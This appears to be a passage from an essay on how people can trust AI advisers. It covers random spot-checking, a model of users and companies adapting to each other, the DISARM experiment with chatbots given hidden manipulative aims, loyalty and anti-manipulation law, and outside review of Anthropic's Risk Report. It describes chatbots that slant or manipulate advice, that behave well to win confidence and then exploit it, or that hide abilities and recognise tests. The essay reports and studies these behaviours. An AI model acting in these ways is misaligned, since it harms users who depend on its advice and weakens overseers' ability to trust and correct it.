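Testers can check for some effects of a bad motive. They could give a chatbot a thousand invented deposit disputes, telling it in half of them that its client is a landlords' association, and compare how often it recommends settling. This wouldn't establish the system's motive, but it could reveal a slant large enough to cost tenants money. A tenant couldn't run this test, though, and a subtle system might show its slant only to people who seemed unlikely to complain.

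### How often should users check?

Checking also takes time, and someone who checks everything gets little benefit from having an adviser. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often, and studies what happens when users and AI companies keep adapting to each other.

In one of their examples, a company earns 4 units in each round that a user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs 0.5 a round, and the penalty for an unsafe one is 0.1. If users never check, an unsafe company makes 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5, so being unsafe pays. But if users check every time and leave after one bad round out of ten, the unsafe company averages only

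(4 − 0.1) / 10 = 0.39.

A company then does much better by being safe, even though the penalty is small. Users can get most of this benefit with less effort, for example by checking every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then checking a quarter of the time. With a safe company, this takes an average of 4.75 checks over ten rounds.

When every company is safe, users who never check do better than users who do, so checking becomes rare and unsafe companies return. In the simulations with a small penalty, companies settled on safety when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at a cost of 1, users eventually stopped using the technology. Safety lasts when the penalty is larger than the cost of being safe and the cost of checking is low enough that users still check now and then.

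In this model, each company is either safe or unsafe throughout, so none behaves well for three rounds to win the user's confidence and then exploits it. A chatbot that models the tenant well enough to predict when she will check could do this. Her best defence is to check at random. Unlike tossing a coin over whether to settle, this doesn't force her into a worse choice. If she checks each answer with a probability of one in four, the chance that ten misleading answers all go undetected is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. This assumes that she recognises a misleading answer when she checks it, which is realistic for a false deadline and much less so for a slanted summary.

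### An AI that helps people understand it

The AI could also help people understand it, an approach Been Kim and colleagues (2025) call *agentic interpretability*. They want systems that talk with users, work out what users have misunderstood about the system, and help them understand it better, whereas most interpretability research treats a model as an object to examine. The tenant's chatbot, for example, might notice that she thinks it has read the flat's inventory when she has only sent the contract, and tell her it hasn't before she relies on its advice about the carpet.

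This approach is attractive because the side that understands the other better uses that advantage to narrow the gap. A good teacher does the same when she works out why a pupil keeps getting fractions wrong. The approach is also the most direct route to mutual understanding, since each side would correct the other's misreadings.

There is little evidence for this approach, though, and Kim and colleagues propose it without showing that it works. GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence in their predictions about the model far more than the accuracy of those predictions, and Li and Yin showed that a system can choose explanations that steer people's decisions. A chatbot that knows what the tenant misunderstands could correct only the errors whose correction wouldn't hurt its owner's interests. Kim and colleagues consider the approach less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the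 model may be deceptive.

An AI can also shape a user's views without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal assistants learn their values and influence them in return. Let V be what the user values, M the assistant's model of it, and E the values that would suit her circumstances best. In a simplified version without friends or random changes of mind, each step brings

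change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V).

The assistant learns about the user at rate λ. The user learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant pulls her back with strength α towards its picture of her, which is always slightly out of date.

If her circumstances change steadily, by an amount v per step, these equations settle down with the user behind by

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

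For example, if v = 0.01 and w = λ = 0.1, she lags by 0.1 without the assistant's influence and by 0.4 with α = 0.3. The gap between her and the assistant is v/λ in both cases, and in this model that gap determines how much she trusts and uses the assistant. She therefore falls further behind without gaining any more reason to distrust it. Tomašev and colleagues call situations like this *trust traps*. If the assistant learns faster, with λ = 1, her lag at α = 0.3 falls to 0.13.

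The model shows why a feeling of mutual understanding can mislead, although its numbers aren't measurements of real people. The user and the assistant may predict each other well because the assistant has made her more predictable. A fair test of agentic interpretability would therefore measure whether users can predict what the system does in new situations chosen by someone other than the system.

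### Warning people during the conversation

An interface could point out what a chatbot is doing, instead of users asking the chatbot to explain itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 Americans. Each asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone with a question about money towards risky choices. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

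People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without the warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The warnings helped much more than simply telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them had in earlier experiments, perhaps because DISARM identified the particular words and the motive behind them. The result also comes close to an experiment on Baier's test, because most of the chatbot's influence disappeared when people found out how it worked.

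With DISARM's warnings, people rated the chatbot's intentions and ethics much lower, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. They did not resist in about 40% of their messages. When they did object, they usually argued with what the chatbot said. They challenged its motives in fewer than one message in 20.

A warning system might also make people distrust AI in general, even when it gives good advice. General trust fell in both groups during the study, but Smith and colleagues had told everyone about the manipulation before measuring trust again. Only the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study can't show how much harm a false alarm about an honest one would do.

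False alarms would be hard to avoid at present. The researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, then passed that choice to DISARM. A real manipulator wouldn't disclose its tactics. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of them agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49 when labelling 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11.

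Better models might narrow the gap between the classifier and humans, but they can't resolve the disagreement among humans, which probably reflects the same uncertainty philosophers have about what counts as manipulation. An alarm based on unusual behaviour, like the receiver's in the ultimatum game, doesn't have to identify the tactic, but it requires a good model of normal behaviour. The company that runs a chatbot could supply much better information about the chatbot's aims than any outsider could infer from its words, but the company has little reason to do so unless the law requires it.

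### Duties of loyalty

The law already deals with people who have to depend on experts they can't judge. A lawyer or trustee owes a client a *fiduciary* duty to act in the client's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts. The client doesn't have to understand the expert's reasoning, because the duty limits how the expert may use their greater knowledge.

The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for what he calls *information fiduciaries*, companies that hold a lot of information about their users. The duty would forbid the company behind the tenant's chatbot from using her fear of hearings against her. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that earns its money from advertising also has duties to its shareholders, and can't be loyal to both them and its users. The objection is serious because a duty that goes against a company's whole business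 will need constant enforcement.

Baier's account of parents suggests changing how the company makes money, because the best reason to rely on someone is that what is good for you is also good for them. Subscriptions align the company's interests with its users' better than advertising does, though not perfectly. Even a lawyer who takes a fifth of whatever his client recovers may prefer a quick settlement, because he would do all the extra work of seeking more for only a fifth of the extra money.

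A breach of loyalty is hard to prove if nobody can tell slanted advice from a mistake. In human cases, courts have sometimes dealt with this by banning the conflict of interest itself, so that the client doesn't have to show that it affected the advice. For example, a rule against an adviser taking money from both a landlord and a tenant would be much easier to enforce than a rule against caring too little about the tenant.

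### Limits on profiling and manipulation

A narrower approach restricts what companies may do with personal information. Baier describes village postmen who read her postcards and told her the news when they delivered them. One knew that her relatives were coming and that she had moved, so he brought the post to her new address without being told to, but a blackmailer could have used the same knowledge.

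A complete ban on profiling would therefore prevent some helpful uses, such as the tenant's chatbot working out that she has forgotten her photographs of the flat. European data-protection law has a more selective rule, *purpose limitation*, under which a company that collects data for one purpose can't freely use it for an incompatible one. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans online platforms from using profiling to target advertisements at users they know to be children.

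Such rules protect privacy but would probably do less to prevent manipulation than one might expect. A short personal profile added less than half a point to a chatbot's persuasiveness in the largest experiment, and the chatbots in Sabour and colleagues' study steered people with little more than a hidden aim. Limits on profiling may matter more for systems that learn from months of one person's reactions, but nobody has tested this properly.

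The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 the Act has provided for fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

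The Act sensibly covers effects as well as aims, since a system can pick up harmful tactics in training without anyone planning them. But the word "purposefully" may leave some doubt about whether the Act covers such cases. The other conditions are hard to meet too. The tenant would have to show that she wouldn't have settled anyway, and half a deposit might not count as significant harm. Harm to groups also counts under the Act, which could help when a chatbot costs many people a little each. But someone would first have to notice the pattern, and the company has most of the records.

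### What outside assessors could confirm

Outside assessors can see some of what users can't. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic argues that its Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The report breaks this argument into eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as the models hiding more than Anthropic believes or recognising tests more often. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude. This could expose a bad argument, which people can then check for themselves, but Claude's approval is hardly evidence that Claude is safe.

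Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no other special access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They could also compare the internal report with the public one, and the examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider who only reads a company's report can thus find gaps in its argument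 and in what it tells the public, but can't establish what the models would do.

METR soon got much closer to the evidence when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That second conclusion was presumably unwelcome to Anthropic, so its publication is some evidence of METR's independence.

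Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, because it might help rival developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR also depends on the company's cooperation. Mother Jones points out that companies still decide how much access such groups get, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. A regulator with a legal right of access could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about losing that access.

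METR's agreement about misalignment also had a basis that may not last. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. As models become more capable, Anthropic will need evidence about how they would use their abilities, and according to Cotra, there are no settled methods yet for producing it.
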